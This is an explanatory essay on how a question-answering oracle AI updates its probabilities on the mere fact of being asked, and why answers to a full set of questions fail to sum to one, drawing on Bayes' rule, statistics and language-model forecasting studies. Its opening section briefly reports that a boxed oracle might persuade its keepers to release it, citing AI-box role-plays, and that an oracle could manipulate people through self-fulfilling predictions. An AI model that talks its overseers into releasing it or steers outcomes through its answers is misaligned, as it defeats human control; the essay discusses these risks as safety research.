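# Counterfactual oracles and the problem of an oracle updating on the question it is asked

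## How can a question change the answer an oracle gives?

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. The idea apparently began with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to the *Oracle AI* entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom analysed it in detail in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). A very capable system that pursues its own goals could do enormous damage if those goals were slightly wrong, whereas an oracle leaves the acting to people. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) adds that libertarians, communists and religious groups could never agree on what a safe autonomous AI looks like, because each would want it to carry their own values. They could all agree on a safe oracle, since it need only stay in its box and answer accurately.

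Armstrong did not conclude that oracles are safe. A clever enough oracle might talk its keepers into letting it out, and the paper cites role-playing experiments in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing the boxed AI, persuaded the human gatekeeper in three attempts out of five. That danger comes from what the oracle says, but the questions it is asked also cause trouble, even if it is honest and has no wish to escape. Armstrong touches on this when considering whether keepers could limit what an oracle learns by restricting its input. He expects this to achieve little, because an oracle can deduce a great deal from any question. A superintelligent oracle would also draw these inferences better than its keepers, who therefore could not tell how much they had revealed.

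For Armstrong this leak was a matter of security. It also affects the answers themselves.

### The lottery question

*The Observer Effect for belief measurement*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, opens with a story in which Alice asks Bob for the probability that she has won the lottery. Bob first thinks of dividing one by the number of tickets. Then he wonders whether she is asking because she won, so he gives a higher number.

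Between his first thought and his second, Bob learned only that Alice had asked, and he thinks a winner would be more likely to ask than a loser. The lottery itself did not change, since in the natural reading of the story the draw is over and Alice's ticket has already won or lost.

To express how far his number should move, let X be the event the question is about, here that Alice's ticket won. Let A be the event that someone asks the question about X. Let K be everything else Bob knows, including how many tickets the lottery sold, how it works, and what sort of person Alice is. Bob's *prior answer* is P(X | K), the probability of X given K, which is the number he would give before taking account of Alice's question. After he takes account of it, his number is P(X | K, A).

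A conditional probability like this comes from throwing possibilities away. Bob starts with all the ways the world might be that fit K, discards those in which Alice never asks, and looks at how much of the remaining probability belongs to worlds in which she won:

P(X | K, A) = P(X and A | K) / P(A | K)

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bob is unlikely to have a direct sense of P(X and A | K). He may have a decent sense of how Alice behaves when she wins and how she behaves when she loses, and Bayes' rule lets him work from that. The most convenient version uses odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 1 in 4 is odds of 1 to 3. As the entry LessWrong's *Bayes’ Theorem* sets it out, the rule has three parts: posterior odds, prior odds and a likelihood ratio. In Bob's case:

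P(X | K, A) / P(not-X | K, A) = [P(X | K) / P(not-X | K)] × [P(A | X, K) / P(A | not-X, K)]

The left side is the odds after hearing the question. The first bracket is the prior odds. The second bracket is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the question is if X is true divided by how probable it is if X is false. The formula comes from writing out the conditional probabilities of X and not-X and dividing the first by the second. P(A | K) appears in both and cancels, so Bob doesn't need to know how often Alice asks him this sort of question overall.

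The post attaches no figures to the story, so take some for illustration. The lottery sold a million tickets and one of them won. Bob thinks that Alice would ask him with probability 0.5 if she had won. She might be bursting to tell someone. If she had lost, she would probably have forgotten the whole thing, and Bob puts the chance of her asking at 0.001. Then:

- the prior odds are 1 to 999,999;
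- the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.001 = 500;
- the posterior odds are 500 to 999,999, or roughly 1 to 2,000.

So Bob's answer rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 1 in 2,000. Counting people gives the same result. If all million ticket holders behaved as Bob expects Alice to, about 1,000 losers and an average of 0.5 winners would ask him, so about 1 in 2,000 of the people asking would be a winner.

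Alice has still almost certainly lost. Her question made it 500 times as probable that she had won, but that probability was so small to begin with that it rose by only about 0.05 percentage points. The same likelihood ratio has a much larger effect on an event that was less unlikely. It raises a 0.1 percent chance to about 33 percent, and a 50 percent chance to 99.8 percent.

Bob's update depends only on the ratio between Alice's probability of asking if she had won and her probability of asking if she had lost. If she were shyer, and would ask with probability 0.05 as a winner and 0.0001 as a loser, the ratio would be 500 and Bob should arrive at the same 1 in 2,000 chance that she had won. If she asked him after every draw as a running joke, the ratio would be 1 and Bob should stay at one in a million.

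Both probabilities come from the *asking protocol*, the possibly random rule that determines which question the asker puts in each possible state of the world. Alice may never have thought of herself as following a rule, but Bob has to assume something about how she decides to speak. Yudkowsky makes a parallel point about statements in an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Someone who hears "The 4th coinflip came up heads" learns that a speaker with some particular way of choosing what to say said those words, and has to infer from that how the coin landed. The same reasoning applies to a question, even though it asserts nothing.

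Bob's number therefore depends on what he believes about Alice as much as on the lottery. Someone else who was just as good at arithmetic and knew as much about the tickets could give a very different answer because he had different beliefs about when she asks questions.

### What the oracle reports

According to the post, Bob's predicament is general. When someone asks an oracle for the probability of an event, the oracle gives the probability of the event given that someone asked about it. In the notation above, it reports P(X | K, A) rather than P(X | K). The difference between the two is the *query update*.

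The asker may have wanted P(X | K), the probability before the oracle takes the question itself as evidence. Suppose a mechanic hears a faint knock in an engine and asks an oracle how likely the engine is to fail this year. The oracle reasons that mechanics mostly ask about engines that worry them, so it raises its estimate. If the mechanic treats that estimate as a neutral baseline and raises it again because of the knock, the knock is counted twice. Asking again will not recover the baseline, because A is already true and the oracle knows it. Adding a disclaimer to the question may not help either.

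The post also considers reading the prior answer directly from the machine, without asking the question. It suggests this may fail because the oracle might not store an explicit list of probabilities and might compute them only when it receives a query, leaving nothing to read beforehand.

The thesis applies only to oracles that treat being asked a question as evidence and have some view of when people ask. A program that divides one by the number of tickets will return one in a million to anybody, however suspicious the circumstances, because it ignores the other evidence. Bob forms his estimates from all his evidence, and people usually want an oracle because it would be good at doing that.

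### Clue, cause and prophecy

The post's title borrows the term "observer effect," which normally means that observing a thing changes the thing itself. Farnam Street, a popular website on reasoning, gives the example of people who behave differently when they expect others to see them. It contrasts them with the moon, whose orbit stays the same whether or not anyone has a telescope on it. Alice's question likewise leaves her ticket unchanged. The title's comparison works only because the question measures Bob's belief, which it does change.

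Bob's case is easy to confuse with cases in which asking or answering a question about an event actually changes the event. To illustrate these, suppose a regulator asks an oracle for the probability that a possibly troubled bank will fail this month.

A question may give the oracle evidence about its subject. Regulators seldom ask about banks that look sound, so when a regulator asks about one, the oracle has reason to think that bank is in worse shape than most, even though asking does not weaken it. The question also serves as evidence in the case of Alice and Bob.

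Asking the question may also affect the outcome. Suppose depositors hear that the regulator has been asking about their bank, and they withdraw so much money that it fails when it would otherwise have survived. The oracle's answer plays no part in this failure, which could happen even if the answer were reassuring or the oracle gave none.

Finally, the oracle's answer may influence the world once someone reads it. This is the *answer effect*, and the self-fulfilling prophecy is the familiar example. For instance, the oracle gives a high figure, the newspapers print it, and depositors withdraw their money because of what they read.

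Conditioning on A by Bayes' rule combines the clue with the causal effect of asking, because it uses the fact that banks fail more often when regulators have asked about them, whatever the reason. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of banks would fail this month if left alone, and that the regulator asks about half of those but only 5 percent of the rest. Suppose also that the inquiry always leaks, and that 2 percent of the banks asked about that would otherwise have survived fail because of the leak. Before any question arrives, the oracle's probability that a bank will fail is about 1.1 percent, which allows for the chance that the regulator will ask about it. After the question, the probability is about 11 percent.

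If the regulator had picked the bank at random, the question would give the oracle no information about the bank's health. It would still leak, though, and the probability of failure would be about 3 percent. So about 2 points of the roughly 10-point rise come from the harm done by asking, and about 8 come from the clue. All 10 are part of the query update as defined above. The regulator would probably want to keep the 2 points, since the leak is a real danger to the bank, but the other 8 may repeat what the regulator already knew. This complication does not come up in the lottery story, because no question asked after the draw can change a ticket.

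The answer effect, by contrast, depends on which number the oracle gives. Suppose that publishing any figure above 5 percent would start a run that gives the bank a 90 percent chance of failing, while any lower figure would calm depositors and reduce that chance to 2 percent. An oracle that published its 11 percent estimate would be badly wrong. Publishing either 90 percent or 2 percent would make that figure correct, so an oracle choosing between them would also be choosing how likely the bank is to fail.

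LessWrong's *Oracle AI* entry lists the ability to influence people through predictions among the proposed dangers of systems built purely to predict. In *Contest*, a post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong describes a design that must pick its answer from a fairly short list. The answer is still a self-confirming prediction, but having few options leaves less room for manipulation. Armstrong's other design, the counterfactual oracle, answers as if it expected nobody ever to read the answer, according to the summary in *Oracle paper*.

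Both designs address the effects of an answer after it leaves the oracle, but the query update happens before then. If someone had torn up Bob's reply before Alice could read it, it could have had no effect, but the number written on it would still have been 1 in 2,000.

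## When is being asked evidence, and is it a mistake to use it?

Bob changed his lottery answer only because he had some idea of when Alice asks questions. Statisticians have long studied the same difficulty with statements, where the listener has to allow for how the speaker decided what to reveal. Much of what they found applies to questions too.

### The three prisoners

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2002) use an old puzzle to show why ordinary conditioning can go wrong. A prison holds three men, here called Adam, Ben and Carl, and will execute two of them. Adam does not know which two, so he puts his own chance of dying at 2/3. He tells the jailer that at least one of the other two is certain to die, so the jailer would give nothing away by naming one who will. The jailer names Ben.

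That leaves either Adam or Carl to live. If the two are still equally likely, Adam's chance of dying has fallen to 1/2. But it would also have fallen to 1/2 if the jailer had named Carl, so Adam could have reached the same estimate without asking anyone, which means there is a mistake in the reasoning.

Grünwald and Halpern argue that Adam calculated his chances in the wrong space. The *naive space* contains only the states of the world: Adam lives, Ben lives, or Carl lives. The *sophisticated space* pairs each state with what the listener hears in it, so it also reflects the jailer's protocol. Here it has four members. If Ben lives, the jailer has to name Carl, and if Carl lives, he has to name Ben, because he will not tell Adam that Adam will die. If Adam lives, the jailer can name either of the others.

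The puzzle leaves open how he chooses in that last case. Suppose he names Ben with probability q. The chance that Adam lives and the jailer names Ben is then q/3, and the chance that Carl lives and the jailer names Ben is 1/3, so:

P(Adam lives | jailer names Ben) = q / (1 + q)

If the jailer tosses a coin, q is 1/2 and Adam's chance of living is 1/3, the same as before he asked. If the jailer names Ben whenever he can, the chance is 1/2, as Adam naively calculated. If the jailer avoids naming Ben whenever he can, Adam is certain to die. Adam's chance of living after hearing the same answer therefore depends entirely on q.

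### Coarsening at random

The naive space is much easier to work in, so it would be good to know when it gives the right answer. Let W be the set of possible states, and suppose the listener learns that the true state lies in some subset U. Naive conditioning crosses out every state outside U and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Grünwald and Halpern's Theorem 3.2, which they credit to the statisticians Gill, van der Laan and Robins, gives the exact condition under which this works:

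P(listener learns U | w) = P(listener learns U | w′), for any two states w and w′ in U that have positive probability

All the states that the message leaves possible must have been equally likely to produce it. Statisticians call this condition *coarsening at random*, since a set of states is a coarser description than a single state. A coin-tossing jailer violates the condition because he is certain to name Ben if Carl lives, but names Ben only half the time if Adam lives.

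The condition always holds if the possible messages never overlap, since each state then allows only one message. The jailer's two messages do overlap, because both are true if Adam lives, and no protocol makes the naive calculation right for both. It is right when the jailer names Ben only if he names Ben every time Adam lives, but then naming Carl would prove that Adam will die.

### From statements to questions

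Grünwald and Halpern's theorem is about statements. What follows for questions is a derivation from it, not a result in their paper.

A question normally asserts nothing. Alice could have asked about her ticket whether it won or lost, so her question crosses out no state of the world. In the theorem's terms, U is the whole of W, and naive conditioning leaves every probability where it was. The naive answer is therefore the prior answer, P(X | K). Putting W in place of U in the condition shows when that answer is right. The oracle may ignore the question exactly when

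P(A | w, K) = P(A | w′, K), for any two states w and w′ that the oracle considers possible

So being asked provides no evidence about the state only if the question is equally likely in every state. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a state after the question is its earlier probability multiplied by P(A | w, K) / P(A | K), and this multiplier is 1 for every state only if P(A | w, K) is the same in all of them.

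Under this condition, being asked changes none of the oracle's probabilities. If only X matters, a weaker condition is enough: the likelihood ratio for X must be 1. Suppose an apprentice asks the oracle about every engine that comes into the garage, while his boss never asks about any. When the oracle is asked about an engine, it can infer that the apprentice is at work today. It learns nothing about the engine if the shifts are unrelated to the state of the engines.

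Some questions do rule out states. "Will the bridge collapse again?" implies that it has collapsed before, and the oracle should treat that part as a statement. The theorem also assumes that the world doesn't change while the listener learns about it. This assumption is false for the regulator whose inquiries leak, because asking about a bank can make the bank fail.

Questions are still easier to handle than the jailer's answers. Grünwald and Halpern describe a case with three possible observations, all true in every possible state. Coarsening at random can hold in this case if the probability of each observation is the same in every state. An asker who always asks one of three questions and chooses it by rolling a die would meet that condition.

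People seldom choose their questions at random. A laboratory test is a question that a doctor asks about a patient, and doctors order far more tests for sick people. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and whom doctors had graded on a standard scale of health. Patients in class 4, who are seriously ill, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. These are ratios of days, not likelihood ratios for any one test, but they leave little doubt that an order alone is evidence about the patient's health. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports that doctors often order measurements because they already suspect something, and that the pattern of missing tests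 may also reflect the patient's condition.

An oracle cannot tell from the questions alone whether being asked is evidence. In the longer version of *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern discuss a proof by Gill and his co-authors that nobody can test for coarsening at random by looking only at the messages, because any set of message frequencies could have come from a protocol that satisfies the condition. For example, if mechanics ask about a tenth of all engines, they might be choosing at random or they might be choosing the worst tenth. To tell which, the oracle would have to find out which engines later failed, including those nobody asked about.

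### When the oracle does not know the asking protocol

So the oracle often has to answer without knowing how the asker chose the question. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) treats this ignorance as a game. A quizmaster sees the true outcome and picks a true message about it, trying to make the contestant's forecast as bad as possible. The contestant hears only the message and tries to keep the expected loss low. A *minimax* strategy for the contestant makes the worst possible expected loss as small as it can be. Van Ommen and colleagues accept that real informants are rarely this hostile. The minimax forecast is still attractive because it caps the expected loss however the informant chooses the message.

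Their first example uses a fair die. Someone throws it out of sight and can announce either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. They announce the first. Naive conditioning gives each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. But suppose the thrower chooses by coin toss whenever both announcements would be true. In 6,000 throws, we would expect them to announce the lower set 3,000 times, and the die to show a three in only 500 of those cases, so the probability of a three is 1/6.

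If the contestant does not know how the thrower chooses, the minimax forecast under logarithmic loss is 1/3 each for one and two, and 1/6 each for three and four. Logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The forecast is a compromise between the case where the thrower always announces the lower set after a three and the case where the thrower never does.

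The same game can be applied to an oracle, though this step is again a derivation. Van Ommen and colleagues prove that the quizmaster never needs a message whose set lies inside another message's set. A question excludes nothing, so its set contains every other message's set. The quizmaster can therefore do no better than ask the question in every state, which makes the question uninformative. Under logarithmic loss, the contestant's best reply is the prior answer.

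Grünwald and Halpern (2004), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, reach a similar result with a shorter argument. They imagine a doctor who is deciding whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor has no idea which. Many doctors would ignore the address, and Grünwald and Halpern prove that this is minimax optimal when the link between the observation and the outcome could be anything. The best action under the prior has the same expected loss whatever the link is, while any other action does worse under at least one possible link.

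The more obvious approach is to consider every possible link between the truth and the question, and condition on the observation under each one. This can make an oracle's answers worse. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 1 percent. The asker might ask only when the event is true, or only when it is false, so after the question its probability could be anything from 0 to 1. This loss of precision is called *dilation*. If the oracle had to say yes or no and prepared for the worst case in that range, it would toss a coin and be wrong half the time, whereas always saying no would be wrong 1 percent of the time. Grünwald and Halpern cite an observation by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld that such an agent would pay to avoid hearing the information.

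Dilation has defenders. Adam's chance of living starts at exactly 1/3 but could be anything from 0 to 1/2 after an unpredictable jailer speaks. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* describes this spread as arguably acceptable, because it is easy to see where it comes from.

The minimax case for the prior answer also has a weakness. The 1 percent error rate is an average over all occasions, including those when nobody asks. If people asked only when the event was true, an oracle that always said no would be wrong every time anyone consulted it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) concludes that, in general, the right minimax decision depends on which game the agent is playing. For an oracle, the decision depends a good deal on whether the game includes the occasions when nobody asks.

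Total ignorance of the protocol is unusual. Most people know that mechanics ask about engines that worry them. Grünwald and Halpern say that ignoring an observation may stop being optimal once the agent knows something about the link between the observation and what it is predicting, and that an agent who knows the link completely should condition on the observation. If an oracle is sure only that the likelihood ratio lies between 1 and 20, an event with a 1 percent prior has a probability between 1 percent and about 17 percent after the question, so answering with the prior gives the lowest value in that range.

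An oracle could also assign probabilities to the possible protocols and learn from experience. *When Ignorance is Bliss* includes the simplest version, in which every pair of values for P(A | X, K) and P(A | not-X, K) is equally likely at the start. The first question then doesn't change the odds of X, because it is as likely to count against X as for it. If the oracle next learns that X was true on that occasion, the second question multiplies the odds of X by 4/3.

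With a longer record, the effect becomes substantial. Suppose the oracle has seen the outcomes for 1,000 engines. Ten failed, and mechanics had asked about eight of them. The other 990 survived, and mechanics had asked about 99 of those. Grünwald and Halpern's formula gives a likelihood ratio of about 7.4, close to 8, the result of dividing 80 percent by 10 percent. If the oracle had given an engine a 1 percent chance of failing, it would raise that to about 7 percent when a mechanic asked about it.

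This kind of learning can mislead at first. In one of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, an agent with four past cases sees a pattern where none exists, and its expected loss is about 14 percent higher than if it had ignored the observation. But when the link between observation and outcome is perfect, an agent that learns predicts correctly, while one that ignores the observation is wrong half the time. An oracle that sees enough outcomes will come to know its askers fairly well and will update on their questions.

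### The doctor's double count

*The Observer Effect for belief measurement* treats this update as a defect. It mentions the familiar advice that Bayesians should update on the fact that they observed the evidence as well as on the evidence itself, which Adam failed to do. According to the post, the problem with an oracle seems to be the opposite, because the asker wants it *not* to update on hearing the question.

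Suppose a disease affects 1 percent of a doctor's patients, and one symptom is 20 times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it (a likelihood ratio of 20). For a patient with the symptom, the odds of having the disease rise from 1:99 to 20:99, so the correct probability is about 17 percent.

Now suppose the doctor sees the symptom and asks an oracle how likely the patient is to have the disease, without mentioning the symptom. The oracle has information that she asks only about patients with the symptom, so it infers the symptom from the question and answers 17 percent. The doctor takes this as the base rate for her patients and multiplies the odds by 20 again, which gives 400 to 99, or about 80 percent. She may now order a dangerous treatment for someone who probably doesn't have the disease.

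Yet the oracle's forecast was accurate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have the disease, and the symptom appears in 80 of them and in 396 of the other 9,900, which fits a ratio of 20. The doctor asks about 476 people, and 80 of them, or about 17 percent, are ill. If the oracle answered 1 percent each time, the doctor would expect only about five cases. P(X | K, A) is therefore *calibrated* over the occasions when someone asks, unlike P(X | K).

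What goes wrong is the combination of the oracle's answer with what the doctor does next:

| Oracle's answer | Doctor accepts it as final | Doctor adds the symptom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent, ignoring the question | 1 percent | 17 percent |
| 17 percent, inferring the symptom | 17 percent | 80 percent |

The doctor can reach 17 percent with either kind of oracle if she knows which kind she has. Either can mislead her if she is wrong about which kind she has. For example, an oracle that ignores the question misleads a doctor who expects it to have inferred the symptom from being asked.

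Defenders of updating can appeal to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which Grünwald and Halpern summarise. It says that an agent with a single prior distribution should, judged by that prior, always condition on all the information it has. But the theorem concerns one agent who both holds the information and makes the decision. Here the oracle and the doctor each have some of the information, and what they have partly overlaps. The theorem implies that the doctor should use the symptom, but she can't work out from it whether the oracle's number already takes the symptom into account.

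### When the question is only a partial clue

In the example so far, the question reveals the symptom perfectly, so a doctor who understood this could accept the 17 percent. Usually a question is a less reliable sign. Suppose she asks about every patient with the symptom and, as a precaution, about a tenth of the rest. She then asks about some 1,428 of the 10,000 patients, and 82 of them have the disease. The likelihood ratio of the question drops from 20 to about 6, and a calibrated oracle answers about 6 percent.

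For a patient with the symptom, 6 percent is too low as a final answer, since the right answer is still 17 percent. It is also too high as a starting point, because the doctor gets about 55 percent if she then updates on the symptom. The oracle doesn't have the doctor's information about whether her patient has the symptom, so its 6 percent is an average over patients who have it, whose chance is 17 percent, and patients who don't, whose chance is about 0.2 percent.

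She could correct the answer by dividing the oracle's odds by 6 before multiplying them by 20. In general, if the symptom is the only thing connecting a doctor's question to the disease, double counting it makes her odds too high by exactly the factor by which the oracle raised its odds because she asked. But she would need to know that factor, and the oracle gave her only a probability.

The best argument against updating seems to be that the asker can build on the prior answer without knowing anything about the oracle's opinion of her. To build on the updated answer, she has to know what the oracle believes about when she asks questions, and she may never have thought about that herself.

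When the asker can describe her evidence, she may be better off including it in the question. An oracle that is given the symptom can answer 17 percent, and if the symptom was her only reason for asking, the fact that she asked is no further evidence. But a doctor may ask because a patient looks unwell, and may be unable to describe what she noticed.

### Experts who know too much about the case

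Forensic science has had a similar argument about human experts. A fingerprint examiner reports whether two prints match, and a court weighs that report with the other evidence. Bill Thompson's *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* describes how the US National Commission on Forensic Science distinguished two kinds of background information. *Task-relevant* information changes how probable the observed patterns are if the prints have the same source, or if they have different sources. For instance, an examiner should know that a print came from a curved surface. *Task-irrelevant* information does not change those probabilities and affects only the examiner's impression of how likely the suspect was to be the source before the prints were compared.

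News that the suspect has confessed would normally be of the second sort. If it nudges the examiner towards declaring a match and the jury also hears about it, the confession counts twice, like the doctor's symptom. *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, an overview of research in the field, reports that some people defend letting examiners see such context on the grounds that it makes their decisions more accurate. But in Thompson's model of the process, task-irrelevant information may lead examiners to accept weaker resemblances as matches, which can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

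Thompson's result is about thresholds for declaring a match, so it does not apply directly to an oracle that reports probabilities. Some crime laboratories keep the case file from the examiner, but that remedy does not apply directly either, because an oracle must receive the question to answer it.

Someone who does not share the asker's evidence may well prefer the updated answer. Suppose a hospital manager who has not examined any patients wants to know how many beds to reserve, and sees only the oracle's replies to the first doctor's 476 questions. If the oracle answered 17 percent each time, the replies add up to about 80 patients, which is the number who are ill. If it gave the prior answer, the manager would reserve five beds.

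## Why do the answers to a complete set of questions fail to add up to one?

An asker who wants the prior answer might try to work it out by asking about every alternative. Suppose an engine has exactly one fault, in the pump, the belt or the valve, and a mechanic asks the oracle for the probability of each. If the three answers add up to more than one, he at least knows that something has inflated them, and perhaps he can scale them down.

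The LessWrong post about Alice and Bob argues that the answers need not add up to one because each question gives the oracle different evidence. The probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses have to add up to one only when they all rest on the same evidence.

### Three fresh copies

Suppose the three faults are equally likely. The oracle believes that the mechanic asks about only one fault per engine, choosing the true fault with probability 0.6 and each false one with probability 0.2. To keep one question from affecting the next answer, he puts each of his three questions to a fresh copy of the oracle that has no information about the other copies.

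The copy asked about the pump can find its answer by counting. Out of 300 engines, 100 have a bad pump, and the mechanic would ask about the pump for 60 of those. He would also ask about it for 20 of the 100 engines with a bad belt and 20 of the 100 with a bad valve. So 60 of the 100 engines that prompt this question have a bad pump, and the copy answers 0.6. The same method gives 0.6 for each of the other two copies, so the three answers add up to 1.8.

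None of the copies has made a mistake. Their full beliefs look like this:

| Question the copy heard | Pump | Belt | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the pump? | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Is it the belt? | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Is it the valve? | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The numbers in each row add up to one, but the mechanic hears only the diagonal, which takes one number from each row. The rules of probability don't require the numbers on the diagonal to have any particular sum.

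The total can be much larger than one. If all million ticket holders in Alice's lottery asked fresh copies of Bob, each would hear about 1 in 2,000, and the answers would add up to about 500, although only one ticket wins. The total can also be too small. Suppose a mechanic mostly asks about faults he wants to rule out, choosing the true one with probability 0.2 and each of two false ones with probability 0.4. He would hear 0.2 for each of the three faults, a total of 0.6. Even when the total is exactly one, some answers may be too high and others too low.

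Economists and philosophers usually treat such totals as a sign of irrationality, because a gambler can profit from them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who thinks the Democrats and the Republicans each have a 60 percent chance of winning the same election. Someone could similarly sell each copy of the oracle a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if the fault it was asked about is the real one. He would collect $1.80 and pay out $1. But each copy agreed to its price without knowing about the other two questions. A copy that knew the mechanic was asking about all three faults would have no reason to favour any of them.

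### Three players in turn

A single oracle that remembers everything does not solve the problem. Suppose Dora, Emil and Fay hold the only three tickets in a lottery, and one of them has won. They take turns in that order, and each can ask the oracle about their own ticket or stay silent. The oracle assigns equal probability to everyone asking and to only the winner asking.

Dora asks. She was certain to do so if everyone asks, but had only a 1/3 chance of doing so if only the winner asks. The oracle therefore raises its probability for "everyone asks" from 1/2 to 3/4. In that case Dora's chance of having won is 1/3, and otherwise she has certainly won:

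3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2

Then Emil asks. Two people have now asked, so it can't be true that only the winner asks. The oracle tells Emil 1/3, and when Fay asks, it tells her 1/3 too. The answers add up to 7/6.

The oracle's probability has changed since it answered Dora. If she asked again, it would answer 1/3, and the three current answers would add up to one. The original sum is 1/6 too high because it combines an old answer with two newer ones.

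Question order also affects people's answers, though not necessarily for this reason. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50 percent of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57 percent did when asked about Al Gore first. Gore's figure was 68 percent when he came first and 60 percent when he came second. Kang also tried to measure order effects in a small language model, but it gave nearly certain answers to 17 of 18 pairs of questions, and some results changed with the labels for yes and no. We can therefore learn little from this pilot about how order affects language models.

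### Renormalising

Dividing each answer by the total, called *renormalising*, makes the answers add up to one. In the mechanic's case this gives the correct prior, 0.6/1.8 = 1/3, but only because his three faults are alike in every respect.

Renormalising the lottery answers gives Dora 3/7, or about 43 percent, and Emil and Fay about 29 percent each. All three tickets are equally good, and Dora's number is higher only because she went first.

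With fresh copies, the order of the questions doesn't matter, but renormalising still fails if the hypotheses were not equally likely to begin with. Suppose the pump is at fault in 90 percent of engines, and the belt and valve in 5 percent each, while the mechanic's habits stay the same. Each question now has a likelihood ratio of 3. The answers are about 96, 14 and 14 percent, which renormalise to 78, 11 and 11. The pump's probability could rise only slightly, while the other two nearly tripled, so dividing all three by their total lowers the pump's probability too much.

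The mechanic could do better if he knew that the likelihood ratio was the same for all three questions, even without knowing its size. He would divide the odds of each answer by the same factor, adjusting it until the probabilities added up to one. Only a factor of 3 does this, and it gives back 90, 5 and 5 percent. If the ratios differ, he has three unknowns but only one equation.

More elaborate repairs have had limited success. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that put related questions to a language model and adjusted the answers to make them more consistent. It did better on the consistency checks they had designed it for, but not on other checks, and its forecasts were no more accurate. They used models from 2024, and newer ones might respond differently.

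### Averaging over every order

The post also describes asking the questions in every order and averaging the answers. Three players can take their turns in six orders, each of which needs a fresh copy of the oracle. Each player hears 1/2 in the two orders where they go first and 1/3 in the other four, so everyone's average is 7/18. These averages still add up to 7/6, but they are now equal, so renormalising them gives the right answer, 1/3.

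The number of runs grows very quickly, because n hypotheses have n! orders. Ten hypotheses would need 3,628,800 runs of ten questions each. Rotating the order puts every hypothesis in every position once in only n runs, so three runs would be enough for Dora, Emil and Fay. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) uses this shortcut for the order of options within a multiple-choice question.

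Neither version works when questions are more likely under some hypotheses than others. Suppose Emil and Fay always ask, while Dora is equally likely to be someone who always asks or someone who asks only if she has won. She hears 1/2 wherever she comes in the order, because the others' questions reveal nothing. Emil and Fay hear 1/3 if they ask before her and 1/4 if they ask after her, which averages 7/24. After renormalising, Dora has about 46 percent and the others about 27 percent each. Averaging removes the effect of order, but Dora's question is still evidence that she won.

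A simpler method is to ask about an event and its opposite, then average the answers. If each question raises the oracle's odds for the outcome it mentions by the same factor, the two effects cancel when the asker averages the log odds for the event. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) averaged the probabilities instead, which improved calibration for four of five language models. The paper takes this as support for the view that models lean towards yes. Models could lean that way without inferring anything about the asker, and the method would not fully correct an oracle that learned more from one question than from its opposite.

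### One question for the whole distribution

The mechanic could instead ask for all three probabilities at once. An oracle that obeys the rules of probability will then give numbers that add up to one, since they all rest on the same evidence. He also no longer singles out one fault, which had inflated the earlier answers.

Asking for all the probabilities in one request makes them add up to one, but the oracle still treats the request as evidence. Suppose 70 percent of a doctor's coughing patients have a cold, 29 percent have flu, and 1 percent have a rare lung disease. She seldom needs help with colds and flu, so she asks for a full list of probabilities in only 2 percent of those cases, but she asks in 40 percent of cases of the rare disease. An oracle that knows this will answer about 59 percent for a cold, 24 percent for flu, and 17 percent for the rare disease. These add up to 100 percent,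 but the rare disease is about 17 times as probable as it was before she asked.

So a coherent set of answers can contain a large query update. Incoherence can also occur without one, because real systems can give incoherent answers even to a single question. In Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues' *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), language models gave each of 48 teams a probability of reaching the World Cup semifinals. Four teams reach them, so the probabilities should add up to four, but in several of the 28 sets of forecasts they did not.

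### Incoherence in language models

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) reports the experiment that most resembles the fresh copies. Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and divided the next day's return into four ranges. The models then gave probabilities for all 14 events that these ranges can form, with each question in a separate session. They measured incoherence as the profit that a gambler could guarantee per dollar staked. In one especially bad case, a model gave two adjoining ranges 40 and 38 percent but their combination 82 percent, which guaranteed the gambler about 1.1 cents per dollar. The average profit across 100 cases ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2.

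When GPT-OSS-120B was given all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost vanished. This would happen if the separate questions had been giving it different evidence, but also if the model simply made its answers consistent once they were all in front of it. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95 percent of them were identical in all five runs. Adding a note that the asker had drunk coffee that morning made the answers significantly less coherent, and it is hard to see what a rational forecaster could learn about a stock from that.

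In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested whether the answers add up to one. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied, and they asked about each label separately. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the three answers added up to 1.14 on average and to more than one for 159 of the items.

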